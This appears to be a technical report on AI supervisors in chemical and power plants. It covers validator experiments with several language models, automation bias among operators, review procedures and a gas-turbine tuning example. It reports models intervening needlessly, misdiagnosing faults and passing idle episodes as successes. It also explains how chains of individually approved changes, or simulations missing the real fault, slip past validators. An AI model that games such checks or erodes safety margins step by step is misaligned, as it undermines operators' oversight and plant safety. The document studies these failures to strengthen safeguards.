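Alhazmi wrote 13 scenarios. In five, the plant's basic control could handle the disturbance, so the AI should have left it alone. In another five, basic control let the reactor reach its pressure trip. The other three required a change of product grade that basic control couldn't deliver. Alhazmi ran each scenario with three noise seeds, which are different sets of random measurement error, for 39 episodes per configuration. An episode lasted 48 simulated hours unless the plant shut down first.

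The AI received a summary of alarms, trends and distances to the limits, and could try out an action in a simulator before proposing it. It ran when an alarm sounded and at regular checks, at least 15 minutes apart and no more than 12 times an episode. Each time, it could choose one action from a restricted list:

- change one of nine setpoints
- switch on one of two ready-made control features that basic control leaves off
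- run one of four prepared procedures, such as a staged production cut
- do nothing
- shut the plant down in an orderly way, which counted as a failure.

The AI could not move a valve directly. The validator first checked the setting's range, the size of the move, the time since the last change to that setpoint, and the number of actions so far. For setpoint changes and control features, it then simulated the next six hours with and without the action. It rejected the action if the simulation predicted any of these:

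- a trip that doing nothing would avoid
- a trip more than six minutes earlier than doing nothing would cause
- a pressure or temperature margin below its minimum, and further below than doing nothing would leave it.

The AI could revise a rejected proposal once. Alhazmi compared four AI configurations with basic control and with engineered advanced control, which has both extra features switched on from the start.

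| Supervisor | Episodes kept within limits (of 39) | Trips | Proposals rejected by fixed checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic control only | 24 | 15 | – |
| Engineered advanced control | 39 | 0 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high effort (main model) | 39 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low effort | 38 | 1 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 | 0 | 13 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37 | 2 | 27 |

A plant can stay within its limits and still run poorly. In the dangerous scenarios, the main model kept the flow of one raw material about 19 percent below the engineered control's level. In one grade-change scenario, it did nothing in all three episodes and left the product 13.6 percentage points from its target, yet all three counted as successes. It corrected the grade once Alhazmi added the gap between the target and actual grade to its summary.

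### What happened without the validator

Alhazmi repeated the main model's 39 episodes without the simulation check, and then with no validator. The plant stayed within its limits every time. In the original run, the simulation check had never rejected anything, and the fixed checks had rejected only three proposals, all at or just past a limit. With no validator, those three proposals went through and did no harm.

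This is the best evidence so far that a capable model may not need per-action checks to keep a plant within its limits. But Alhazmi removed only the validator, which was the last of several safeguards. The AI still had to choose from the restricted list and could still try its ideas in the simulator first. The main model also needed the validator least. GLM-5.2 had nine times as many proposals rejected, and Alhazmi did not test it without the validator.

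Thirty-nine episodes are also too few to show that a safeguard is unnecessary. If each episode had a 7 percent chance of ending in a trip, all 39 would still finish without one about one time in 17. The real uncertainty is larger because the episodes repeated only 13 scenarios.

A fixed rule table also kept the plant within its limits. It used ordinary alarm responses, such as cutting production when the pressure became critical, and had the same summary, list of actions and validator as the AI. But the main model named the right fault in all 15 dangerous episodes, compared with 2 for the rule table, although Alhazmi counted an episode as correct if any diagnosis during it was right.

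The rule table could succeed because switching on the ready-made features was enough to resolve the dangerous scenarios. Much of the credit for safety therefore belongs to the engineers who prepared those features. The study doesn't show how the AI would handle a fault that nobody had prepared a response for. Anyone considering an AI supervisor for a power plant should first try a rule table on the same scenarios, since it is cheaper and far easier to test.

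All of this took place in a simulation of a chemical process, with no comparison to human operators, so it can't show whether an AI could safely act without an operator's approval in a power plant.

### A second experiment with weaker models

Validators made more difference in Vyas and Mercangöz's experiment, which used smaller models and 20 scenarios with one to three faults each. Without AI, the plant stopped in 18 scenarios. The table shows how many of the 20 ended in a stop with each kind of check. The AI judge was a second call to the model that had made the proposal. The rule checks covered evidence, authority and operating procedure.

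| Model | No validator | AI judge | Simulation | Rule checks | Rule checks and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano, decisions only on new events | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

Vyas and Mercangöz ran each case only once, so a difference of one or two stops could be chance. The larger differences suggest that checks help most when the model is weak or acts often. Llama, the smallest model, stopped the plant 13 times without a validator and 7 times with rule checks. When GPT-5 nano could keep making new decisions, its stops fell from 9 to 5. The AI judge was the least useful check and may have made results worse for both models, which fits the evidence that a model tends to miss its own mistakes.

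The rule checks may have helped Llama by requiring it to fill in a structured record of its evidence and the procedure steps it had followed, rather than by rejecting bad proposals. In four scenarios where a pump failed, Llama did nothing without a validator, but with the rule checks it started the standby pump within two and a half minutes. Vyas and Mercangöz can't separate the effect of the record from the effect of the rejections, but a plant could get both by requiring the same record with every recommendation.

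In four other scenarios, the condenser lost most of its cooling, and none of the single actions that Vyas and Mercangöz evaluated could keep the plant within its limits. A validator can't make any of those actions acceptable, so the right response is to call the operator.

### Changes that pass one at a time

Three of the 156 AI-supervised episodes in Alhazmi's main experiment ended in a trip. Every action the AI took in those three had passed the validator.

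In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 5 at low effort misdiagnosed an imbalance in the raw materials as a sticking valve. It made a series of corrections while the level in one vessel rose to its limit. At high effort, in the same scenario with the same noise, it identified the imbalance and cut production in stages, and the plant kept running.

GLM-5.2 caused the other two trips, both through longer sequences of actions. In one, it intervened in a disturbance that would have passed on its own, and its changes eventually drained a vessel. In the other, it diagnosed the fault correctly, then dropped that diagnosis and began correcting a loss of feed that had not happened. Alhazmi notes that the validator checked one action at a time over a fixed period and could not predict the effect of the whole sequence.

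Comparing each change with doing nothing can miss a gradual loss of safety margin, because "doing nothing" means keeping the changes that the AI has already made. Suppose the validator rejects any change that reduces the safety margin by more than 0.2, and the AI makes four changes that reduce it by 0.15 each. All four pass, but the margin falls from 1 to 0.4. If the validator had instead compared each change with the settings from before the AI's first change, it would have rejected the second, because the total reduction would have reached 0.3.

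A plant can therefore add a third run to the simulation that removes all the AI's changes since the start of the shift. It can also cap how far the AI may move each setpoint in a shift, whatever the size of each step. In *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) warn that an agent's errors can accumulate as it repeatedly observes and acts. They also find that monitoring during operation is still poorly integrated into such systems.

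Requiring a clear benefit would also reduce the number of changes. The AI intervened in 42 of Alhazmi's 60 episodes that needed no action. Only one of those 42 ended in a trip, but each unnecessary change is another chance for a sequence to go wrong.

### When the simulation leaves out the real fault

Alhazmi's simulation modelled a normal plant and did not include the actual disturbance, so it could predict that an action was safe when the action later contributed to a trip. This happened in both of GLM-5.2's failures.

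A leaking water tank shows how. Suppose a tank holds 20 tonnes of water above its low-level trip, and an AI proposes running it 5 tonnes lower. A hidden leak is draining 10 tonnes an hour more than the supply pump can replace. If the level drops by 5 tonnes within a few minutes of the change, the two possible simulations give these results:

| | Doing nothing | Making the change | Alhazmi's rule |
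|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation without the leak | Stays at 20 tonnes | Settles at 15 tonnes | Accept |
| Simulation with the leak | Trips after 2 hours | Trips after about 1.5 hours | Reject |

Both simulations start from the correct water level, so checking the measurements isn't enough to prevent the error. The opposite error, blocking the right action, is also possible. Cutting the plant's load might reduce the demand for water and protect the tank, but a simulation without the leak would show only lost output, so a validator that required a clear benefit would block the cut. That requirement should apply to changes meant to save money, not to responses to a fault.

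Vyas and Mercangöz used an exact copy of the plant, including its faults, as their simulation, so their results for the simulation check are a best case. They also paused the plant while the AI and the validator worked, whereas a real plant would have kept changing during the two to seven minutes that each decision took with the simulation check.

*Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026) tests how wrong a safety check's assumptions can be before it fails. The check is a filter that keeps a vehicle inside a corridor, using an assumed value for the tyres' grip. The vehicle never left the corridor when that value was right, and the filter still worked when the value was off by about 0.10. With the real grip at 0.92, however, an error of 0.20 led to violations in 40 to 43 percent of trials, and an error of 0.30 led to violations in about 90 percent.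 Assuming too little grip was almost as bad as assuming too much, because the filter's overcautious commands could also push the vehicle out. A power plant should therefore run its simulation with several plausible values, such as different fuel qualities and degrees of boiler fouling, and accept only changes that pass with all of them, since it can't rely on pessimistic assumptions to make the simulation safe.

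Tightening the limits can compensate for smaller errors in the simulation. *A predictive modular approach to constraint satisfaction under uncertainty* (2025) adds a margin to the limits in a drug production process and looks for a margin that prevents violations without being too cautious. Suppose a steam temperature limit is 1,010°F and the simulation's errors have a standard deviation of 2°F. If the validator accepts only predicted peaks up to 1,006°F, a change with a predicted peak of exactly 1,006°F would exceed the real limit about 2 percent of the time, if the errors are normally distributed.

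A margin can't cover a fault that the model leaves out. The validator can look for such a fault by starting the simulation an hour in the past, running it up to the present with the settings the plant used, and comparing the result with the measurements. In the tank example, the simulated level would be 10 tonnes too high. When the gap is that large, the validator should stop approving changes based on the simulation and alert the operator. A small gap is less conclusive, because a model that has matched the plant in steady running may still be wrong about the effect of a new change.

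### Screening proposals for a reactor

A simulator can also help operators choose among many proposals. Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, trained a small language model to move a nuclear reactor's control rods. They suggest that the model could generate dozens of candidate actions in seconds, and operators would then screen these in a simulator.

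Lee and colleagues trained the model on 100,000 simulated power changes. Given a starting power and a target, it produces six numbers that set the position, timing and speed of two groups of rods. In 2,000 simulated tests, the reactor ended within 5 percent of the target power 97.4 percent of the time and within 1 percent 92 percent of the time. A simple proportional controller, tuned separately for six kinds of power change, came within 5 percent in 75.8 percent of the tests.

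Each test covered only a single power change from the same starting rod positions, with no sensor faults or abnormal conditions. Lee and colleagues also trained a separate version on two sets of starting positions. It came within 5 percent of the target in 99.6 percent of tests from the usual positions and 90.3 percent from the other set, where its worst error was 21.2 percent.

The study did not test the screening. The model produced one command for each test, and the simulator ran it unchecked. The failures suggest which checks might have worked. Most came from commands that moved both groups of rods at once, which succeeded in only 23 of 75 attempts. A fixed rule sending every such command to a person for review would have caught 52 failures and delayed 23 good commands. Engineers would need to try the rule on new tests, because it is based on failures in these ones.

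A maximum step size might not have helped, because it would have confined the model to the changes it handled worst. The model succeeded in every power change of more than 10 percent, but in only 86 percent of the smaller ones. Engineers should therefore check how accurate an AI is at the step sizes they plan to allow.

Screening with the simulator that produced the AI's training data would also miss any error the two share, as in St. Petersburg. Choosing the best of many candidates tends to pick one whose benefit the simulator overestimates. Suppose 50 proposed settings are equally good, and the simulator's heat-rate predictions for them have unrelated errors with a standard deviation of 0.2 percent. The best-looking setting will appear about 0.45 percent better than it is. A plant can avoid much of this overestimate by using one model to pick the candidate and a different one to estimate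 its saving.

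## How operators accept or reject a recommendation

A validator can test a recommendation only against the limits and the model that engineers gave it. The operator also knows what is happening at the plant that day, and in advisory mode decides whether the change goes ahead. That decision protects the plant only if the operator examines the evidence first. In experiments, many trained people followed wrong advice even though they could have found the evidence against it in a few clicks.

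### What the operator knows that the software doesn't

Even when a recommendation has passed every automatic test, the operator may know relevant facts that the software lacks. Suppose an optimiser proposes raising the steam temperature from 1,000 to 1,005°F. A technician may be about to recalibrate a steam thermocouple, so its reading will soon jump for reasons unrelated to the steam. Or the grid's control centre may have phoned to ask for 100 megawatts less in twenty minutes. Staff could type these facts into the software, but the facts usually arrive by phone, by radio or at the shift handover, and many stop mattering within hours.

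Operators also know the history of individual instruments. A thermocouple may pass every test today even though technicians have replaced it twice this year. An operator who remembers the replacements can ask a colleague to take a reading at the pipe before deciding whether to accept the recommendation.

Memory and experience can also mislead operators. At Three Mile Island, the shift supervisor had a plausible but wrong explanation for the hot drain pipe. The review should therefore ask what the operator already knows and also make the operator look at specific evidence.

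### The review procedure

For the steam temperature proposal, the review could go like this:

1. **Read the proposal.** The screen shows the current setpoint, the proposed one, the predicted effects on fuel use and tube temperature, and the time when the proposal expires.
2. **Look for a reason to wait.** The operator checks the shift log, the open work permits, which list maintenance under way, and any messages from the grid's control centre.
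3. **Take the named readings.** The plant's rule for this adjustment names two: the temperature of the tube metal, from thermocouples that the AI doesn't use, and the position of the spray valve. If the valve is already almost closed, the controller has little cooling left to remove, and the steam may never reach 1,005°F.
4. **Accept, reject or defer.** The operator accepts if the readings fit the proposal and there is no reason to wait, and rejects if the evidence contradicts it. If evidence is missing or the obstacle is temporary, the operator defers.
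5. **Record the decision.** The record includes the readings and the reason.

The engineers who write the rule should choose the readings, because an AI that picks its own supporting evidence may show only the data that led to its error. A chart beside the recommendation can help the operator understand it, but the chart is part of the AI's supporting evidence, so it doesn't count as a named reading.

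An operator should be able to reject a cost-saving change without proving that the AI is wrong. The operator should also be able to defer the decision, because otherwise an unsure operator must either accept something unchecked or reject something that may be good. A deferred proposal is easy to forget, so the operator should enter what the decision is waiting for and when to look again, such as "after the thermocouple calibration, by 3 p.m." The AI will usually have to recalculate by then.

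Operators can fill in the record quickly when it has a short list of reasons and room for a comment. If three operators choose "doubtful instrument" for the same thermocouple in a week, maintenance staff know to repair it.

Accepting a recommendation should take the same effort as rejecting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment of AI risks by an international group of experts, describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI help. They were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra work. If operators had to give a written explanation only for rejections, they would be more likely to accept recommendations.

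### Eighty-eight students and a wrong diagnosis

Automation bias results in two kinds of error. A commission error means following wrong advice from an automated aid, and an omission error means missing a problem because the aid didn't point it out.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, measured commission errors in a task similar to control room work. They paid 88 engineering students to supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system, which kept oxygen, pressure and other conditions within range. When something broke, a red light came on and an automated aid gave a diagnosis. If the participant confirmed the diagnosis, the aid carried out the repair. Participants could first check the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, which each stayed visible for ten seconds. They also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and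 click on an icon whenever it appeared.

The participants had spent about four hours learning the system, including how to find faults without the aid, and had passed a test. The researchers told them the aid was reliable but imperfect and that they should always check it.

The aid then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one. Half the participants had also seen it give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. The table shows how many followed the final wrong diagnosis.

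| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had never seen the aid fail | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20.4%) |
| Had seen it fail once | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

Seeing one failure had a statistically significant effect, but the number of correct diagnoses did not. The size of the benefit is uncertain because there were only 11 errors in total.

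Participants who had seen an early failure also checked more thoroughly. Among participants who worked through all 20 correct diagnoses, those who had seen the failure opened 97.4 percent of the readings needed to verify the aid, compared with 92.0 percent for the others. Their stated trust gradually recovered as the aid kept getting diagnoses right, but they went on checking just as carefully. A plant therefore can't rely on operators' stated trust in an AI to determine whether they check it.

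Six of the 11 people who made the error had not opened all the readings they needed. The other five had opened them all, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen when the researchers questioned them immediately afterwards. Three of these four said the nitrogen flow was normal, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but it was much lower. The fifth person knew that the evidence contradicted the aid but followed the aid anyway, and could not give a clear reason. Of the 77 people who caught the error, only four failed to recall all the readings they had checked.

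The researchers call this "looking but not seeing". Because it happens, a computer log showing that an operator opened the right screens is weak evidence that the operator checked the recommendation.

### Does it matter how much the aid does?

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports the same 88-person experiment and another in which 56 students used the same simulator. One group of 14 worked without an aid. A second group had an aid that only diagnosed the fault, and a third had one that also listed the right actions. The fourth group's aid also carried out the actions once the participant confirmed them. After 18 correct diagnoses, each aid gave a wrong one.

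Of the 42 people with an aid, 18 followed its wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 without one, 13 identified the same fault correctly, so the aid misled people about a fault that most of them could have diagnosed themselves.

The errors were spread fairly evenly, with six in the group that received only a diagnosis, seven in the group that also received a list of actions, and five in the group whose aid did everything. If this holds in a power plant, making operators type in a new setpoint instead of pressing "accept" won't by itself stop them from following bad advice.

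Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading they needed. People who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, presumably because they noticed something didn't fit. Those who missed it went through the readings at their usual pace.

The aids were still useful. When they were right, participants identified nearly every fault correctly, compared with about 91 percent for the group working by hand. If people follow wrong advice 43 percent of the time and get everything else right, an aid would have to be wrong this often before it caused more errors than it prevented:

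9% ÷ 43% = 21%

An AI that is wrong only 1 percent of the time would therefore greatly reduce the total number of errors, but this calculation treats all errors as equal. The AI could prevent many small errors and still do more harm than good if operators follow one wrong recommendation that cracks a rotor.

Participants checked diagnoses less thoroughly when checking took more work. They opened 97.6 percent of the necessary readings when two were enough to verify a diagnosis. When they also had to make test adjustments to the system, they completed 91.1 percent of the necessary steps, and those whose aid handled the whole task skipped the most steps. A rule that requires operators to check two or three decisive readings will probably work better than one that requires ten.

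Manzey and colleagues report that error rates in earlier experiments with this simulator ranged from 21 to 75 percent, so none of these figures can predict how often a particular plant's operators would follow bad advice. The participants were students, and the aids gave scripted diagnoses, whereas a modern AI can generate arguments for its answer. The sessions lasted a few hours, but an operator might work with the same optimiser for years. That experience could make the operator better at spotting bad recommendations or much less inclined to check for them.

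### Professionals and newer AI

Professional experience protects somewhat against automation bias, but findings differ on how much. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In all four that found none, experts did tasks that matched their real work. Some studies of experts on realistic tasks did find bias, but it was much weaker. Many of the studies that found bias had used online workers, who are paid more for finishing quickly and not penalised for being wrong.

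If that explanation is right, the student experiments may exaggerate the problem for operators, who face the consequences of their decisions. But Ziadeh and Knoche arrived at it by comparing studies that differed in many other ways, and some experts doing familiar work have shown strong bias.

The clearest example comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' confidence, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct rating.

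| Experience | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. But reading a mammogram depends heavily on judgement, while a control room operator can often settle a question by checking a second instrument. A smaller study of 20 radiology residents, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, found a stronger effect of training, with a higher level of training cutting the odds of automation bias by about 90 percent.

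Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment in which pilots made similar errors while dealing with ice on their aircraft. Automated aids improved the pilots' decisions when the information was right, but when it was wrong the pilots did worse than with no aid, even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted the advice. The harm was greater when the aid recommended an action than when it only reported where the ice was. This conflicts with the student experiment, where the type of aid made no clear difference. The icing result gives a plant some reason to show operators the condition of the equipment before recommending an action.

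Language models can also cause automation bias. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians showed this bias in their diagnoses when a leading language model gave them wrong answers.

Research in simulated control rooms is closer to power plant work, but most of it still uses students. In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), Abbas, Amazu and colleagues had 47 chemical engineering students run a simulated formaldehyde plant. All had on-screen procedures, and about half also had an AI that identified the cause of a problem and suggested exact control settings. The AI group responded faster and more accurately and reported a lower workload, but the consequences for the plant were about the same in both groups.

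In the paper's detailed results, the AI group also scored lower on questions about what was happening in the plant, although the abstract says that awareness improved. An operator who recovers the plant quickly without understanding what went wrong may struggle if the AI's next suggestion is bad. The experiment didn't test this, because the researchers treated the AI's suggested settings as the best available.

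Operators can also rely on an AI too little. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which 92 people, mostly students with a few university staff, used the same kind of simulator. Many of those with AI support ignored it and followed the written procedures, and some turned to it only when time was short. Others tried to follow both at once, thought the two conflicted, and gave up on the AI. A recommendation should therefore show which step of the plant's procedure it corresponds to.

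Several of the mistakes came from the screen design. Some participants didn't notice the AI's suggestion, and one pressed the emergency shutdown button while trying to close a window, because both buttons were blue. The buttons for accepting and rejecting a recommendation should look different from each other and from everything else on the screen.

A trial would provide much better evidence than any of these studies if it tested experienced turbine operators on a simulator of their own plant, with a few wrong recommendations among many good ones. A plant that already has a training simulator could run this trial itself.

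### Deciding before seeing the advice

The operator can form a view before the AI's answer appears. The screen might first show only that there is a proposal about the steam temperature. The operator enters whether they would raise it, lower it or leave it alone, and then the AI's value appears.

Reasonable evidence from other kinds of work supports having people decide before they see the AI's recommendation. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people rely on AI more when they see its recommendation first, and that forming a hypothesis beforehand can make their decisions more accurate. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI systems that look for security flaws in software, cites earlier research in which deciding first reduced people's over-reliance. Neither source tested the method on plant operators.

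It would be better to ask an operator "Is there any reason not to raise the steam temperature now?" than to ask whether 1,005°F is more efficient than 1,000°F. The operator can answer the first question from the log, the work permits and the named readings, but may have no opinion on the second, which the optimiser is used to answer.

The answers also let the plant measure how operators rely on the AI. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) studied people watching for cyberattacks on drones and recorded each person's decision before and after they saw the AI's output. A plant could do the same and count how often operators drop a correct first answer for wrong advice, and how often they correct a mistake because of good advice. It would need both counts because the overall rate of agreement with the AI combines these cases.

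Answering first takes time, and operators will probably start answering without thinking if they have to do it fifty times a day. The plant could require them to answer first only for changes that could do lasting damage and for a random sample of the rest.

### Making the operator use the readings

The operator should type in the tube temperature rather than tick a box to confirm having checked it, because a box is easy to tick without looking. The software should then compare the typed value with the one the AI's prediction assumed. In the 2010 experiment, a participant might have noticed that the nitrogen flow was low if they had had to write it down. The researchers didn't test this, so it is an inference from how the participants failed.

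As with a field reading, the operator should enter the value before seeing the one that the AI assumed.

Longer explanations are a less promising remedy for over-reliance. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a study of decision support for industrial tasks, cites research linking stronger over-reliance to more elaborate explanations and harder tasks. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, says that explanations don't reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. But according to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than solving the problem alone.

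An explanation should give the operator something to check. For example, "Tube metal should stay below 1,040°F, and the spray valve should be at least 15 percent open" is more useful than three paragraphs on combustion efficiency.

Operators need the most help with difficult decisions. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) describes two studies in which people often relied on AI appropriately when a decision was easy but relied on it far too much when it was hard. Recommendations that operators can't check with the available evidence therefore belong in a higher approval tier.

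### Planting errors in training

Operators may almost never see a wrong recommendation in normal work. A plant that receives 48 recommendations a day gets 17,520 a year. If 0.02 percent of them were wrong and passed two unrelated checks, as in the earlier example, three or four wrong ones would reach the operators each year. If five crews shared the work, each would see fewer than one a year on average, or about four with the shared fault in that example.

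Training can supply the missing experience. The instructor runs a simulator session in which most recommendations are good and a few are wrong, then shows the operators the wrong ones and the reading that would have revealed each error. The 2010 experiment supports this, since participants made far fewer commission errors after one early failure. It doesn't show how long the effect lasts, because the longest session included only two hours of work with the aid.

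The planted errors must include every kind of failure that matters. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 23 students on an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. For about half of them, the aid missed two faults during training. When the aid later missed another fault, 18 percent of this group overlooked it, compared with 80 percent of those who had only heard that failures were possible.

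However, the training did not help participants reject wrong diagnoses. When the aid named the wrong fault at the end, 74 percent followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. They had learned that the aid could miss a fault, but they still accepted its diagnoses of the faults it found. A plant that uses both a fault predictor and an optimiser should therefore deliberately include missed warnings as well as bad setpoints in training.

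Plants can continue drills after training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions "reliance drills", in which an organisation tests its staff for over-reliance on AI. In a control room, the software could occasionally show a deliberately wrong recommendation, block the action if the operator accepts it, and explain the drill straight away. The plant should run these drills only with cost-saving changes during steady operation, because an operator who suspects a drill during a real emergency might reject helpful advice.

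Drills also provide a measurement that the ordinary record can't. If the AI is right 99 percent of the time, an operator who accepts everything without looking will also be right 99 percent of the time. Planted errors distinguish that operator from a careful one, but only slowly. A crew that misses one planted error in five still has a 7 percent chance of catching all 12 in a year:

0.8¹² = 7%

Managers should combine the results from all crews before deciding whether the review works. They should also avoid using the acceptance rate as a target, since operators can raise it most easily by accepting recommendations without checking them.

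### Keeping manual skill

Relying on an AI can erode operators' manual skills, which would leave them less able to recognise a bad recommendation or to take over if the AI fails.

The 2012 experiment found an early sign of this. At the end of the session, all the participants worked without an aid. Those who had carried out the actions themselves were better at stabilising the system by hand than at the start, while those whose aid had acted for them were slightly worse. The latter group's ability to diagnose faults did not suffer, perhaps because they had still been checking the aid's diagnoses. The effect was weak, but it appeared within hours, and Manzey and colleagues suggest that it could be larger in real work.

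Some evidence over a longer period comes from medicine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had fallen by about 6 percent three months after they began working with it. According to the report, research on such effects is at an early stage.

Entering accepted setpoints by hand may therefore be worthwhile practice for operators, even though it probably won't make them better at rejecting bad advice. They need simulator time for skills they rarely use, such as controlling steam temperature manually during a load change.

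A plant can also switch the advice off for some shifts. Doing this for one shift in twenty loses about 5 percent of the AI's savings and gives operators regular practice choosing settings themselves. Nobody has established how much practice is enough. The plant can set its own schedule by testing operators without the AI every few months and adding practice if their results get worse.

### How many reviews fit into a shift

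A careful review takes time. If a plant receives 48 recommendations a day and each review takes five minutes:

48 × 5 = 240 minutes, or 4 hours a day

With two 12-hour shifts, each operator who reviews recommendations spends two hours, or a sixth of the shift, doing so. The automatic checks will also reject some good recommendations, and investigating those takes longer.

The average also understates the review time needed in the busiest periods. After a change in load, an optimiser may revise many settings at once. Eight recommendations in an hour would take 40 minutes to review, just when the operator most needs to watch the plant.

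The five-minute figure is an assumption. Participants in the 2012 experiment typically needed less than 30 seconds to check an aid's diagnosis and order a repair, but all the evidence was on one screen. Getting a reading by radio might take ten minutes. The plant should time real reviews before deciding how many an operator can handle.

The plant may run short of the operator's attention, but the cost of the operator's time is rarely the problem. At the 500-megawatt plant described earlier, a change that lowers the heat rate by 0.2 percent saves 7.5 million Btu an hour. If gas costs $4 per million Btu, that is $30 an hour, which quickly covers the cost of five minutes of an operator's time.

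Sending operators fewer recommendations to review can protect their attention. Suppose 24 of the day's 48 recommendations are small changes to boiler oxygen that qualify for the automatic tier, and another 6 have predicted savings smaller than the model's usual error. Moving the first group to the automatic tier and dropping the second leaves 18 reviews, which cuts review time from four hours a day to an hour and a half.

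The plant can also limit how many cost-saving recommendations operators see. If an operator can spare an hour per shift to review them, the screen should show no more than 12 per shift, starting with the most valuable, and let the others expire without taking effect. Warnings about equipment faults should not count towards the limit. If good recommendations often expire unread, engineers can look for more adjustments that are safe to automate, or the plant can add staff. Operators asked to review faster would save time mainly by skipping the readings.

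## Making the change and confirming its effect

An approved recommendation is still only a prediction. Operators learn whether it was right by making the change, and how they make it determines how much harm a wrong prediction can do. This section illustrates the whole procedure with a change to a gas turbine's fuel split. The example uses illustrative numbers and compares them with published figures from real machines.

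### The proposal

The turbine has 14 combustors and is running steadily at 160 megawatts. In each combustor, 12 percent of the fuel feeds a small pilot flame and the rest feeds the main flame. The AI proposes cutting the pilot's share to 10 percent and predicts that nitrogen oxides in the exhaust will fall from 14 to 12 parts per million (ppm), where the plant's permit limit is 15 ppm.

Real turbines have similar figures. EPRI's *Tuning Approaches for DLN Combustor Performance and Reliability* (2005) describes a General Electric combustor that sends 17 percent of its fuel to the pilot at full load and can reach 9 ppm, compared with a federal limit of 25 ppm at the time. According to ASME Turbo Expo's *Combustor Design II*, a newer General Electric combustor can reach 5 ppm before its flame goes out. *Demonstration of a gas turbine combustion-tuning method and sensitivity analysis* (Park,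 Choi and Tanahashi, 2019) gives evidence that adjusting the pilot's share of the fuel can reduce nitrogen oxides.

### What the pilot flame does

Nitrogen oxides form mainly in the hottest parts of a flame. Low-emission combustors therefore mix the fuel with far more air than it needs to burn, which keeps the main flame relatively cool. The pilot flame is usually richer in fuel and hotter, so it produces a disproportionate share of the nitrogen oxides.

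The main flame depends on that heat. A mixture with too little fuel burns slowly, and if the flame can't spread as fast as fresh gas arrives, the flow blows it out. According to EPRI, this happens when the mixture has less than roughly half the fuel that the air could burn. Li, Kwon and colleagues (2021) conclude from experiments and simulations that the pilot sends hot gas and reactive molecules back to the base of the main flame, helping to hold the flame in place (*Describing the Mechanism of Instability Suppression Using a Central Pilot Flame*).

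Pressure pulsations can start well before the flame goes out. A small rise in pressure inside the combustor briefly reduces the flow of fuel, and the next fall in pressure increases it, so the heat from the flame rises and falls. If the extra heat arrives while the gas is compressed, it strengthens the pressure wave, and the cycle repeats more than 100 times a second. At 130 cycles a second, the metal goes through about 117,000 stress cycles in 15 minutes. Strong pulsations can crack the combustor's liner, and broken pieces can wreck the turbine blades downstream.

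In Li and colleagues' test combustor, raising the pilot's share of the fuel to 6.5 percent removed a pulsation. The richness of the pilot mixture mattered much more than its total flow, so an AI model that uses only the pilot's share of the fuel could leave out an important factor. More pilot fuel isn't always safer. In some of the group's earlier tests, adding a pilot flame made the pulsations worse by moving the main flame into stronger swirling flow.

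Pulsations can also start suddenly. *A reduced-order mean-field synchronization model for thermoacoustic systems* (2025) explains that a combustor may become unstable gradually or in an abrupt jump as a control setting changes. In *Experiments and modelling of rate-dependent transition delay in a stochastic subcritical bifurcation* (2018), Bonciolini, Ebi and colleagues studied such a jump in a laboratory combustor by varying the amount of fuel in the mixture. The combustor was quiet at one end of the range and pulsated constantly at the other. In between, it switched back and forth even when the setting stayed the same.

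### Writing the stopping conditions first

The proposal has passed the earlier checks: the emissions and pressure readings pass their tests, the new setting is within its limits, the simulation predicts acceptable pulsations, and the operator finds no reason to wait. Technicians have also cleared the tubes leading to the pressure sensors. EPRI warns that moisture in these tubes weakens the signal, which would make a pulsating combustor look quiet.

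Before touching the setting, the operator writes down what would make them reverse the change. Someone who has just watched emissions fall as promised may be tempted to tolerate a little more vibration than they would have accepted beforehand. The conditions for the first step, from 12 to 11 percent, look like this:

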